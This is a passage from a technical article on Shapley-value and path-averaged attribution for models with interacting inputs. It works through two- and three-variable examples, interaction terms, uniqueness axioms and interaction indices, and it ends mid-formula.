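# Path-averaged attribution for models with interacting inputs

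## Changing inputs one at a time from a baseline

Attribution divides a change in a model's output among the inputs that changed. When a bank runs the same loss model two years in a row, its risk managers want to know how much of the change in the forecast comes from the new loan portfolio and how much from the new economic scenario. A lender that turns down an applicant may want to know which facts about the applicant lowered the score. When inputs interact, the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others, so the credit it receives depends on which inputs changed before it. Path-averaged attribution therefore averages each input's credit over several sequences of changes. Its best-known form, the Shapley value, gives every possible sequence the same weight.

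Even someone who can run the model on any input faces this difficulty. *Variable importance and explainable AI* (Owen, 2022) lists the choices that remain: the value an input starts from, the value it moves to, the values the other inputs hold in the meantime, and how to combine the resulting changes into one number.

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, formalize the problem using a function f of n variables, a list r of initial values (the baseline) and a list s of final values (the explained input, whose output we want to account for). They ask for n numbers, one for each variable, that add up to f(s) − f(r). This requirement on the sum is called completeness. No statistical estimation is needed, since the function and both lists of values are exact.

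A function of two variables is enough to show where the trouble comes from. Let

y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂,

with both variables at 0 in the baseline and at 1 in the explained input. The output rises from 0 to 9. To split the 9, one has to look at hybrid inputs, in which one variable already has its final value and the other still has its baseline value. Together with the two endpoints they make four corners:

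| Corner (x₁, x₂) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output y | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

### Credit along one order

The natural procedure is to switch the variables one at a time and credit each with the change in output at its own step. That change is the variable's marginal contribution at the corner where the switch happens. Switching x₁ first moves the output from 0 to 2, and then switching x₂ moves it from 2 to 9, so x₁ receives 2 and x₂ receives 7. In the opposite order, x₂ moves the output from 0 to 3 and x₁ moves it from 3 to 9, so x₁ receives 6 and x₂ receives 3.

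Both orders account for the whole 9, and this is no accident of the numbers. For the order that begins with x₁,

[f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + [f(1,1) − f(1,0)] = f(1,1) − f(0,0).

The output at the intermediate corner is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Such a sum is called telescoping. With more variables, every intermediate corner cancels in the same way. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) gives a three-step example from credit risk, where the gap is between the loss a set of models predicts and the actual loss. The calculation replaces predicted values with actual ones, first for prepayments, then for defaults, then for the loss on each default. The two intermediate forecasts, which mix predicted and actual values, cancel in the total.

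Bank forecasters call this procedure a walk. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes it as exact along the path the analyst selects, but the amount attributed to each input can change materially with the order. In the example, x₁'s credit rises from 2 to 6 when it is changed second instead of first, which moves it above x₂ in the ranking.

An analyst who knows that the changes happened in a certain sequence has a reason to use that sequence. Often there is no such reason, and the result then depends on an arbitrary numbering of the variables. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) points out that sequential decompositions in general are ambiguous until someone picks a permutation, because there is no theoretical reason to prefer one.

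Averaging the two orders removes the dependence on numbering. The variable x₁ receives (2 + 6)/2 = 4 and x₂ receives (7 + 3)/2 = 5, which are their Shapley values for this baseline. The credits still sum to 9 because they do in each order, and the same is true of an average with unequal weights. For example, a weight of three quarters on the order that begins with x₁ gives credits of 3 and 6. Completeness therefore cannot justify equal weights by itself. The argument for them depends on further properties, chiefly that variables with identical roles should receive identical credit.

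### Changes measured singly

Testing each variable on its own avoids the need for an order, but the credits don't add up to the total change of 9. One way to do this is to switch on a single variable from the baseline, then return to the baseline before testing the next. This gives 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, a total of 5, which leaves 4 of the 9 unexplained. The other way is to start from the explained input and switch a single variable back. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 9 to 3, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it from 9 to 2, so the credits are 6 and 7. They add up to 13, which is 4 too many.

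| Way of measuring | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Average of the two orders | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Each alone, from the baseline | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Each alone, from the explained input | 6 | 7 | 13 |

Partial derivatives do no better here. They are 2 and 3 at the baseline and 6 and 7 at the explained input. Because each variable changes by one unit, these values match the two incomplete rows.

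The interaction term 4x₁x₂ causes these differences. It contributes nothing at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and 4 once both variables have their final values. Tests from the baseline change only one variable, so they miss the 4. Tests from the explained input lose the 4 whichever variable is reset to 0, so together they count it twice. Along a single order, the 4 appears only at the second step and is credited to the variable changed second, so each variable's attribution differs by 4 between the two orders. Averaging the orders gives each variable half of the 4, on top of the 2 or 3 it contributes alone. Larger interactions follow the same rule. For the related problem of dividing the variance of an output, *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) states the general rule that a term involving k variables is split equally among them.

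The disagreement disappears without the interaction term. For y = 2x₁ + 3x₂, the corners have outputs 0, 2, 3 and 5. Switching x₁ adds 2 whether x₂ is 0 or 1, and switching x₂ adds 3 whatever x₁ is, so both orders, their average and both kinds of single test give the same answer. These methods also agree for any sum of functions of one variable each, even if the functions are not linear. Sun and Sundararajan prove that only one attribution is possible for such a sum if a variable that does not affect the output must get zero credit and the credits for a sum of functions must be the sums of the credits for its parts. Each variable then receives the change in its own function.

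The two kinds of single test can also give different results in medical statistics. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies a trial that assigned 9,340 patients with type 2 diabetes to the drug liraglutide or a placebo. A patient may die directly, after a cardiovascular event, after damage to the small blood vessels, or after both. Deng and colleagues construct hypothetical regimes in which each transition between these states happens at either the treated group's rate or the placebo group's rate, so the transitions correspond to the variables. Switching one transition to the treated rate generally has a different effect when the others are at placebo rates than when they are already at treated rates. In a simpler model with a single illness, the effect through the illness and the direct effect on death,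 each measured from the all-placebo regime, do not add up to the total effect of treatment. Deng and colleagues therefore define an average over orders, which does divide the total completely.

People disagree about whether the interaction should be divided at all. One could report three numbers for the example, 2 for x₁, 3 for x₂ and 4 for the two together. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) argues for this approach using the example of instant coffee. Neither the powder nor the water makes coffee alone, yet a sequential method credits all the pleasure of drinking it to whichever ingredient is added second. On this view, the joint effect is inseparable, and assigning it to a single ingredient is mechanical. Sun and Sundararajan take the opposite view when they discuss investment portfolios. Analysts commonly report an effect of how much money went into each asset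 class, an effect of the returns within each class, and a "slack term" for the product of the two differences. The slack term makes the sum come out right, but Sun and Sundararajan think it yields no insight.

Whether an equal split is useful depends largely on what the credits are for. Splitting the shared 4 equally gives credits of 4 and 5, the same as for the purely additive function y = 4x₁ + 5x₂, so a reader who wants to understand the function loses information. But someone who has to divide the whole change between two departments, or rank the inputs on one scale, needs a rule for the shared part, and an equal split at least doesn't depend on how the inputs are numbered.

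### The part played by the baseline

All of these numbers are relative to a baseline. When a bank compares this year's forecast with last year's, last year's inputs are the obvious baseline. For a single prediction, someone has to choose one, and a common choice is to set every input to zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that this can produce counterintuitive results, because the meaning of zero may be arbitrary.

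In the two-variable function, the choice of baseline can leave a variable with no credit. Suppose that x₁ records the answer to a yes-or-no question, with 1 for yes, and that another analyst codes the same answer the other way round. A baseline of zeros now means "yes" for that variable, which is (1, 0) in the original coding. The output for the explained case is still 9, but the baseline output is 2. Since x₁ has the same value in the baseline and the explained input, it receives no credit, and x₂ receives all of the remaining 7. Averaging over orders cannot fix this, because it only divides the change in output between the variables, and that change depends on the baseline.

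### Corners, edges and orders

The four corners of the example form a square. Each edge joins two corners that differ in one variable, and the change in output along it is that variable's marginal contribution. These contributions are 2 and 6 for x₁, and 3 and 7 for x₂. Each order of changing the variables is a path along two edges from the baseline corner to the opposite one, and the square has two such paths.

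With three variables, the square becomes a cube with eight corners and twelve edges, and the variables can be changed in six orders to get from the baseline to the opposite corner. In general, n variables give 2ⁿ corners, since each variable has one of two values, and n! orders, since any of the n variables can change first, any of the remaining n − 1 second, and so on. Sun and Sundararajan describe the Shapley average as the mean over all n! walks along the edges of the n-dimensional cube.

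The numbers of corners and orders both grow quickly, but the number of orders grows much faster. Ten variables have 1,024 corners and 3,628,800 orders. The seven possible transitions in the diabetes trial would give 128 corners and 5,040 orders. Different orders pass through the same corners, so a program can reuse the model's output at each corner. Mei and Lin point out that a program that stores these outputs needs at most 2ⁿ runs of the model, and two of those, the baseline and the explained input, are usually available already. The program then only has to subtract stored outputs and average the differences.

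### From games to models

The average over orders comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should divide money they earn jointly. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in a 1953 paper, now available as *A value for n-person games* (2009). He wanted to put a number on the prospect of playing a game, and showed that three axioms determine that number uniquely. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) imagines the players joining in a random order, with every order equally likely. A player's value is the amount he adds, on average, to what the earlier arrivals could earn without him. In one example, a pair of gloves is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. If one trader has a right glove and another has a left glove, the dollar comes entirely from their interaction, as in the coffee example. Whoever arrives second adds the whole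 dollar, so each trader's value is 50 cents.

Owen takes a larger example from the Bank for International Settlements. Three people can each earn $4 million alone. The pairs earn $9, $10 and $11 million, and the full team earns $15 million. The solo earnings add up to only $12 million. The Shapley values are $4.5, $5 and $5.5 million. The team would lose $4, $5 or $6 million if one member left, depending on which one, and these losses do add up to $15 million. With three or more players, interactions of opposite sign can offset each other in the sum, so a set of single changes may happen to satisfy completeness and still differ from the average over orders.

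Economists then applied the same reasoning to shared costs, where several users of a service divide its bill. Completeness there means the shares add up to the bill. Sun and Sundararajan treat attribution as a generalisation of this problem. An attribution may start from any baseline, not just zero demand, and it may include negative credits, which would make little sense as shares of a bill.

Model explanation replaces the cost function with the model and the users with the model's input variables. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trace how researchers developed this approach. Some used the Shapley value to divide a regression's goodness of fit among its variables, retraining the regression on every subset of them. Later work turned to single predictions, and researchers disagreed about what it means for a variable to be absent. One option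 is to average the model's output over the values the variable might have had. Another is to reset the variable to its baseline value, as at the corners of the square. Sundararajan and Najmi call the resulting method Baseline Shapley. Each rule defines a different value function, so the choice of rule can change the credits even when the model, the explained input and the averaging over orders are the same.

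## A purchase cost with three factors: six orders and their average

Sun and Sundararajan illustrate the attribution problem with a firm that regularly buys a good from a foreign supplier. Its cost in each quarter is the product of the amount it buys, the average price per unit in the supplier's currency, and the exchange rate into its own currency:

cost = amount × price × rate.

From one quarter to the next, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. The cost rises from 4 to 90, an increase of 86 to divide among the three factors. The manufacturing department's demand sets the amount, the procurement department negotiates the price, and neither controls the exchange rate. The firm could use the credits to apportion blame between the two departments or decide their bonuses.

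Sun and Sundararajan begin with a method that fails, which multiplies the partial derivative of the cost with respect to each factor, taken at the final values, by the change in that factor. At the final price and rate a unit costs 12 × 1.5 = 18, so the credit for the one extra unit is 18. The credit for the price is 5 × 1.5 × 11 = 82.5, and the credit for the rate is 5 × 12 × 0.5 = 30. The credits add up to 130.5, but the cost rose by only 86.

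Derivatives at the baseline also give the wrong total, with credits of 1, 44 and 2 that add up to only 47. Derivatives halfway between the two quarters give 8.125, 61.875 and 14.625, and their total of 84.625 is close but still wrong. Sun and Sundararajan note that no systematic choice of a single point works in general. Adding up the derivatives along the whole straight line between the two inputs gives the right total, and for this function it gives the same credits as averaging over orders.

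### Eight corners, six orders

With three factors there are eight corners to evaluate:

| Factors at their final values | Cost |
|---|---|
| none | 4 |
| amount | 5 |
| price | 48 |
| rate | 6 |
| amount and price | 60 |
| amount and rate | 7.5 |
| price and rate | 72 |
| all three | 90 |

Each credit in the next table is a difference between two of these costs. For example, when the factors change in the order amount, price, rate, the cost goes from 4 to 5 to 60 to 90, which gives credits of 1, 55 and 30.

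| Order of switching | Amount | Price | Rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amount, price, rate | 1 | 55 | 30 | 86 |
| amount, rate, price | 1 | 82.5 | 2.5 | 86 |
| price, amount, rate | 12 | 44 | 30 | 86 |
| price, rate, amount | 18 | 44 | 24 | 86 |
| rate, amount, price | 1.5 | 82.5 | 2 | 86 |
| rate, price, amount | 18 | 66 | 2 | 86 |
| Average (rounded) | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86 |

The amount's credit ranges from 1 to 18 because the extra unit costs 1 at last quarter's price and rate but 18 at this quarter's. The price gets between 44 and 82.5, and the rate between 2 and 30. The price gets the most credit in every order, so the firm can rank it first without choosing an order. The ranking of the other two is less certain because the rate gets more credit than the amount in five of the orders but much less in the sixth.

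As in the two-variable example, derivatives at the baseline give the credit each factor gets when it changes first, and derivatives at the final values give the credit it gets when it changes last. In this example, these are also the lowest and highest credits in each column.

### The subset formula

Some entries in the table repeat because a factor's marginal contribution depends on which factors changed before it, but not on the order in which they changed. The amount's marginal contribution is 1 if it changes first, 12 after the price alone, 1.5 after the rate alone, and 18 after both. The values 1 and 18 each occur in two orders, while 12 and 1.5 each occur in one.

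The same counting works for n variables. Let S be a set of variables that doesn't include variable i, and let v(S) be the output at the corner where the variables in S have their final values and all others have their baseline values. If exactly the variables in S come before i, they can do so in |S|! sequences, where |S| is the number of variables in S. The n − |S| − 1 variables after i can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. Multiplying these two numbers gives the number of orders in which i makes the marginal contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Dividing by the total of n! orders gives the subset formula for the Shapley value:

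credit of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set. For the amount, the weights are 2/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6, so its credit is (2 × 1 + 12 + 1.5 + 2 × 18)/6 = 51.5/6, or about 8.58.

*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) gives these weights in a form that is easier to interpret. The sets S of each size have a combined weight of 1/n, so we can average a variable's marginal contributions separately for each number of earlier changes, and then average the results. The amount contributes 1 with no earlier changes, an average of 6.75 with one, and 18 with two. The mean of these three numbers is again 8.58.

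Weighting the six orders equally preserves completeness, but weighting each factor's four marginal contributions equally does not. The latter gives 8.125 for the amount, 61.875 for the price and 14.625 for the rate, the same values as the halfway derivatives, with the same incorrect sum of 84.625. Game theorists call this rule the Banzhaf value, and *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (Khmelnitskaya, 1999) uses it as an example of a method that lacks completeness.

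For a pure product such as the purchase cost, Sun and Sundararajan give a way to compute the credits without evaluating every corner. The amount's credit depends on the other two factors only through three numbers: their product with both at baseline (1), the sum of the two products with exactly one factor switched (12 + 1.5 = 13.5), and their product with both switched (18). With n factors, a program can build these sums one factor at a time, so the work for each credit grows with n² instead of 2ⁿ.

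### Dividing the interaction terms

A different way to read the eight corners is to ask how much of the increase appears only when a particular set of factors has changed together. The amount, the price and the rate add 1, 44 and 2 when they change alone. Changing the amount and the price together raises the cost from 4 to 60, by 56. Since the two account for 45 of this separately, their interaction term is 11. In general, the interaction term of a set T is

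m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S),

summed over all sets S contained in T. For all three factors it is

90 − 60 − 7.5 − 72 + 5 + 48 + 6 − 4 = 5.5.

Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, and statisticians call the breakdown of a function into such terms an anchored decomposition. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) explain in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that this decomposition, unlike the more familiar analysis of variance, needs no probability distribution for the inputs. It needs only a baseline and the values to be explained.

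| Factors switched together | Interaction term | Amount's share | Price's share | Rate's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amount | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| price | 44 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| rate | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| amount and price | 11 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| amount and rate | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| price and rate | 22 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| all three | 5.5 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Sum (rounded) | 86 | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 |

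The table divides each term equally among the factors involved, and the column sums are the averages over the six orders. This always happens, because the output at any corner is the baseline output plus the terms of all the sets whose variables have all changed. Along any one order, the term m(T) therefore enters the output when the last variable in T changes, and that variable gets all of it. Over all n! orders, each of the |T| variables is last equally often, so each receives m(T)/|T| on average.

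The interaction terms also explain why the total in the failed attempt is too high. That attempt counts each pair's term twice, as in the two-variable example, and the term for all three factors three times, which gives 47 + 2 × 33.5 + 3 × 5.5 = 130.5.

### Why four properties leave no other division

So far the equal split has come from choosing to average over orders with equal weights. Another approach is to set general requirements for the credits and find which methods meet them. Completeness is one requirement. The dummy property requires zero credit for a variable that never changes the output. Additivity requires that when the output is the sum of two functions, each variable's credit is the sum of its credits for those functions. Symmetry requires equal credits for two variables if changing either one has the same effect, whatever else has changed. *Advances in Value Theory* calls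 this property equal treatment.

Only the Shapley value meets all four when the credits depend only on the outputs at the corners. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) presents a short proof based on one by Dubey from 1975. The proof breaks the outputs down into simple functions called unanimity games. The unanimity game u_T equals 1 at every corner where all the variables in T have changed, and 0 at every other corner. Any set of corner outputs, measured from the baseline output, is the sum of the terms m(T) × u_T.

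By additivity, we can find the credits for each piece separately and add them up. In the piece for T, a variable outside T never affects the output, so its credit is zero by the dummy property. The variables inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal credits. By completeness, these credits add up to m(T), so each is m(T)/|T|. Adding the credits across the pieces gives the averages in the table, so any method that meets all four requirements must produce these averages. Averaging over orders does meet the requirements, so it is the only method that does.

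For the purchase cost, the argument needs one more step. Sun and Sundararajan apply the properties to the function itself, and their version of symmetry, called anonymity, only says that relabelling the variables must not change the credits. That doesn't immediately make the amount and the price interchangeable, because the amount goes from 4 to 5 and the price from 1 to 12. They therefore add affine scale invariance, which means that changing a variable's unit or its zero point must not affect the credits. One can then measure each factor on a scale that runs from 0 last quarter to 1 this quarter. Writing a, p and c for the rescaled amount, price and rate, the cost becomes

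4 + a + 44p + 2c + 11ap + 0.5ac + 22pc + 5.5apc.

The coefficients after the initial 4 are the interaction terms. Within each product, every factor now goes from 0 to 1, so relabelling the factors makes no difference, and the proof above applies.

### Dropping symmetry

Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, showed how each of Shapley's axioms narrows the choice of methods. Without symmetry, the proof still shows that only the variables in T can share m(T), but it no longer fixes their shares. For example, a firm could always use the order (amount, price, rate). This gives credits of 1, 55 and 30 and still satisfies completeness, additivity and the dummy property. So does any other weighted average of the six orders' credits, if the weights are fixed in advance. These averages are called random-order methods because the weights can be read as the probabilities of drawing each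 order.

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper introducing SHAP, a popular family of Shapley methods for explaining models, described symmetry as redundant given their other conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with a product of three features, each equal to 1 in the explained input and almost always 0 in the data. Changing the features in one fixed order gives the last feature a credit of 1 and the others nothing. This attribution meets the remaining conditions but differs from the Shapley value, which gives each feature one third. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) includes a form of symmetry among the conditions for its uniqueness theorem.

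Completeness, additivity and the dummy property also allow methods that are not random-order methods. Suppose the firm gives a weight of 2 to the order amount, price, rate and a weight of −1 to the order price, rate, amount. The weights add up to 1, and the credits still sum to 86. The amount's credit is 1 in the first order and 18 in the second, so its weighted credit is 2 × 1 − 18 = −16. This credit is negative even though the firm bought more, and buying more always raises the cost. Excluding such results requires a condition on the sign of credits.

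Sun and Sundararajan's Theorem 3.2 includes one. It concerns multilinear functions, which are sums of products in which no variable has a power above 1. The theorem has three conditions:

- *Additivity*, as above.
- *A local dummy property*. A variable gets zero credit if the function doesn't depend on it anywhere in the box between the baseline and the explained input.
- *Conditional nonnegativity*. If the function never decreases in a variable within that box, the variable can't get a negative credit when its value has risen, or a positive one when its value has fallen.

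Any attribution method that meets these conditions for all multilinear functions is a "value-variant random order method". Its credits are a weighted average over orders, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1 but may depend on the baseline and final values. Completeness isn't on the list of conditions because it is part of the paper's definition of an attribution.

Conditional nonnegativity prevents negative weights and also limits how independently the interaction terms can be divided. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a broad family of methods, the Harsanyi set, in which each term has its own shares. For the purchase cost, the amount could get all of its two pair terms, 11 and 0.5, while the price gets the 5.5 that belongs to all three factors. No average over orders can give this division, because the amount gets all of both pair terms only if it always changes after the price and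 the rate, and then it also gets the 5.5. These shares give no negative attributions here because all the terms are positive, but they can when some terms are negative. Suppose a fee of 1 falls due as soon as any of the three factors changes. Its terms are 1 for each factor alone, −1 for each pair and 1 for all three, so the same shares would give the amount 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, although changing the amount never lowers the fee.

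If the weights depend on the inputs, the results can be strange. Suppose that the firm switches the factors in order of how far each has moved in its own units, largest first. The price has moved by 11, the amount by 1 and the rate by 0.5, so the credits are 12 for the amount, 44 for the price and 30 for the rate. If the supplier quotes its price per unit in hundreds of currency units instead, the price has moved by only 0.11 and is switched last. The credits for the same purchase are then 1 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 2.5 for the rate.

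Affine scale invariance rules this out. Sun and Sundararajan prove that, for multilinear functions, combining it with additivity, the ordinary dummy property and conditional nonnegativity leaves only random-order methods with fixed weights, and that adding anonymity leaves only the average with equal weights. Sundararajan and Najmi say that infinitely many methods satisfy the four standard properties for functions in general. Their uniqueness theorem for the average over orders requires both affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity, which means that a variable's credit can't fall when its final value rises and the function is non-decreasing in it.

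### How much of the division is fair?

Citing the theorem as evidence that the Shapley value's equal split is fair assumes that the variables deserve equal treatment, because the proof uses symmetry to divide the interaction terms equally. Of the total increase of 86, 47 comes from the factors' separate effects, which every random-order method assigns the same way, and 39 comes from interactions. The assumption matters more for some factors than for others. Procurement's credit of 62.33 includes 44 that the price adds by itself. Manufacturing adds only 1 by itself, so about seven eighths of its 8.58 comes from the equal split.

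The 11 that manufacturing and procurement produced together is the product of one extra unit and a price increase of 11. Doubling either increase would double this term, and it would be zero if either factor had stayed at its baseline value. Manufacturing might argue that procurement should bear most of the 11, since manufacturing bought only a quarter more while the price rose twelvefold. But both changes were necessary and affect the term in the same way, which is a good reason to split it equally when nothing else is known about them.

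Manufacturing could still argue for comparing percentage changes. Suppose each factor grows at a constant percentage rate from its old value to its new one, and the firm adds up the effects along the way. Each factor's credit is then proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its new value to its old one. This gives about 6.16 for the amount, 68.64 for the price and 11.20 for the rate. The method satisfies completeness, additivity and the dummy property, applies the same rule to all three factors, and doesn't depend on the choice of units. It fails only the part of affine scale invariance that concerns the zero point.

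Sun and Sundararajan defend that part with the example of temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places. But amounts, prices and exchange rates have natural zeros, so the condition is less persuasive for their purchase example. The logarithmic method, however, fails if a factor starts at zero, while the average over orders still works because it uses only the outputs at the corners. For the purchase cost, equal treatment leads to 8.58 only if one also accepts that the zero point shouldn't matter.

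The main defence of equal treatment is that there is no prior reason to treat the variables differently, as Sun and Sundararajan say. Il Idrissi and colleagues note that equal weights are the maximum-entropy distribution over orders, so they assume the least about the sequence. This defence is strong if the firm has only the formula and the two lists of values, but weaker if it also knows, for example, that the new price was public before manufacturing increased its order. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models, and causal knowledge of this kind is one reason to weight orders unequally.

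### Is additivity justified?

Sun and Sundararajan give two reasons for requiring additivity. First, if a system consists of separate processes whose outputs add up, an analyst should be able to attribute each process's output separately and then add the credits. For example, a firm with two factories should get the same credit for the exchange rate whether it analyzes all its purchases together or analyzes each factory's purchases separately and adds the results. Second, attribution replaces a complicated function with a list of numbers that add up, so if the function is already a sum, the method should keep that structure.

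*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) offers a stronger defence by showing that additivity need not be assumed. It replaces additivity and the dummy property with strong monotonicity, which requires that if a player's marginal contributions are all at least as large in one game as in another, the player's value is too. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies strong monotonicity, completeness and symmetry. The proof uses just one consequence of strong monotonicity, which is that a player's value depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. For the purchase, this means that the amount's credit must be determined by its marginal contributions of 1, 12, 1.5 and 18. Anyone who accepts this requirement, along with completeness and symmetry, can't reject additivity.

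Khmelnitskaya extends Young's approach to methods without symmetry. With at least three players, a method is a random-order method if it satisfies completeness and the dummy property, depends only on each player's own marginal contributions, and never lowers a player's value when groups containing that player become more valuable and all other groups stay the same. Additivity again follows from these conditions, but not when there are only two players. For example, a method could always give the first player the smaller of their two marginal contributions and the second player the larger of theirs. This method meets all the conditions but isn't additive, because the order it uses can change from one game to the next.

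Researchers turn to axioms because explanations have no ground truth to test them against, as Hama and colleagues note. But Il Idrissi and colleagues think that these axioms provide little justification beyond completeness, since they only govern how to combine the corner values and can't correct a poor choice of those values. This objection is weaker for the purchase, where each of the eight costs is the product of three known numbers, though someone still has to decide which variables to use.

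Sun and Sundararajan use the example of an advertiser who pays for each click to show how much that decision can matter. Between two periods, the price of a click on a search ad doubles from $1 to $2, while the number of clicks stays at 100. The price of a click on an ad on other websites doubles from 1 to 2 cents, and the number of clicks rises from 100 to 10,000. Total spending increases from $101 to $400, but the average price per click falls from 50.5 cents to about 4 cents because most clicks are now on the cheaper ads.

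If the variables are the total number of clicks and the average price, averaging over the two orders attributes about −$2,397 to the price and about $2,696 to the clicks. If the advertiser instead applies the same averaging to each kind of ad separately and adds the results, the prices get $150.50 and the clicks $148.50. Both calculations account for the whole $299 increase. Sun and Sundararajan prefer the separate calculation because both prices went up.

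## AND, OR and additive models: what the average does not show

Averaging over orders replaces each input's several credits with one, so models that behave very differently can end up with the same credits. Four small models show this. Each has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are both 0 in the baseline and both 1 in the explained input. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR outputs 1 if at least one is. The half-sum outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2. XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1.

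| Model | Output at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | Credits, x₁ first | Credits, x₂ first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| Half-sum | 0, ½, ½, 1 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

With AND, the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed, so the input that changes last gets all the credit. With OR, the first change is enough, so the input that changes first gets all the credit. With the half-sum, each input gets ½ in either order. The attribution averaged over both orders is (½, ½) for all three models, and for any other model of the form a(x₁ + x₂) + (1 − 2a)x₁x₂.

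The difference matters to anyone who wants to act on the credits. Suppose an output of 1 means that a lender refuses a loan, and the two inputs record a low income and an unpaid debt. For an applicant with both problems, each input gets a credit of ½, whether the lender refuses only people with both problems or anyone with at least one. Paying off the debt would get this applicant the loan under the first rule but not under the second.

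XOR depends on both inputs, but neither gets any credit. Completeness requires the two credits to sum to 0, because the output is 0 at both ends of the path, and symmetry requires them to be equal, because the inputs play the same role. Zero credit is reasonable when the output doesn't change, but it doesn't mean that the model ignores the inputs. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, make the same point about larger models, where an input can get zero credit even though it takes part in several interactions with different signs.

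### The spread across orders

The credits for the separate orders retain information about the interaction that is lost in the average. With two inputs, the interaction term equals the credit x₁ gets when it changes second minus the credit it gets when it changes first. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR, 0 for the half-sum and −2 for XOR. The range of credits is enough to distinguish the half-sum from the others, but distinguishing AND from OR also requires knowing whether x₁ gets more credit when it changes first or second.

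Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, use the spread as a warning sign. In their example, a random forest trained on Titanic passengers gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96.4% chance of survival. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction and fixes the boy's characteristics one at a time. In the order sex, class, age, the credits are −19, −6.6 and +81.2 percentage points. In the order sex, age, class, sex again gets −19, but age gets +26.6 and class gets +48. Travelling second class therefore lowers the prediction for a male passenger of unspecified age and raises it for a two-year-old boy. The credits for age and class each differ by 54.6 points between the two orders, which is the size of their interaction once sex is fixed. The Shapley value for class, +24 points, does not show the change of sign.

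Gosiewska and Biecek recommend sampling random orders, 100 in their example, and adding bars to each credit to show its full range and its middle half. They call the width of a bar uncertainty. The term is a little misleading because the model and the passenger are fixed, so a wide bar comes from interaction, not noisy data. The bars take almost no extra computation, since a program that estimates the Shapley value by sampling orders has already computed the credits they need.

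With more than two inputs, comparing only the first and last positions can miss interactions. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives an example from a model of census incomes, using weights that move one input earlier or later in the orders. As capital gains move later, their credit first falls and then rises. Their marginal contribution is larger if capital losses are already in the model but smaller if marital status is. It is smallest when marital status comes before capital gains and capital losses come after. When capital gains come before both or after both, the contribution is in between, so comparing only these two positions would understate how much the context matters.

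### Reporting interactions separately

The spread shows that an input interacts with at least one other input, but not which one. The Shapley interaction index gives a number for each pair or larger set of inputs. For a pair, *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes this number as the first input's Shapley value when the second input is always present, minus its Shapley value when the second is always absent.

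The purchase cost from the previous section provides an example. At the new price, the extra unit adds 12 at the old exchange rate and 18 at the new one, an average of 15. At the old price it adds 1 or 1.5, an average of 1.25. The index for amount and price is therefore 15 − 1.25 = 13.75. For any set S of inputs, the formula is

I(S) = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!] × Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L ∪ T).

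The outer sum runs over the sets T that contain no member of S, and the inner sum runs over the subsets L of S. The inner sum measures the interaction among the members of S when the inputs in T have already changed, and the outer sum averages this interaction over the sets T.

These indices can't simply sit beside the Shapley values, because each Shapley value already includes a share of every interaction and the total would count them twice. Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values correct for this. Their n is the largest number of inputs that one term may involve. Since n already stands for the number of inputs here, let k be that limit. A set of exactly k inputs gets its interaction index. When the limit rises from k − 1 to k, the credit of a smaller set S changes by

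B × Σ I(S ∪ K),

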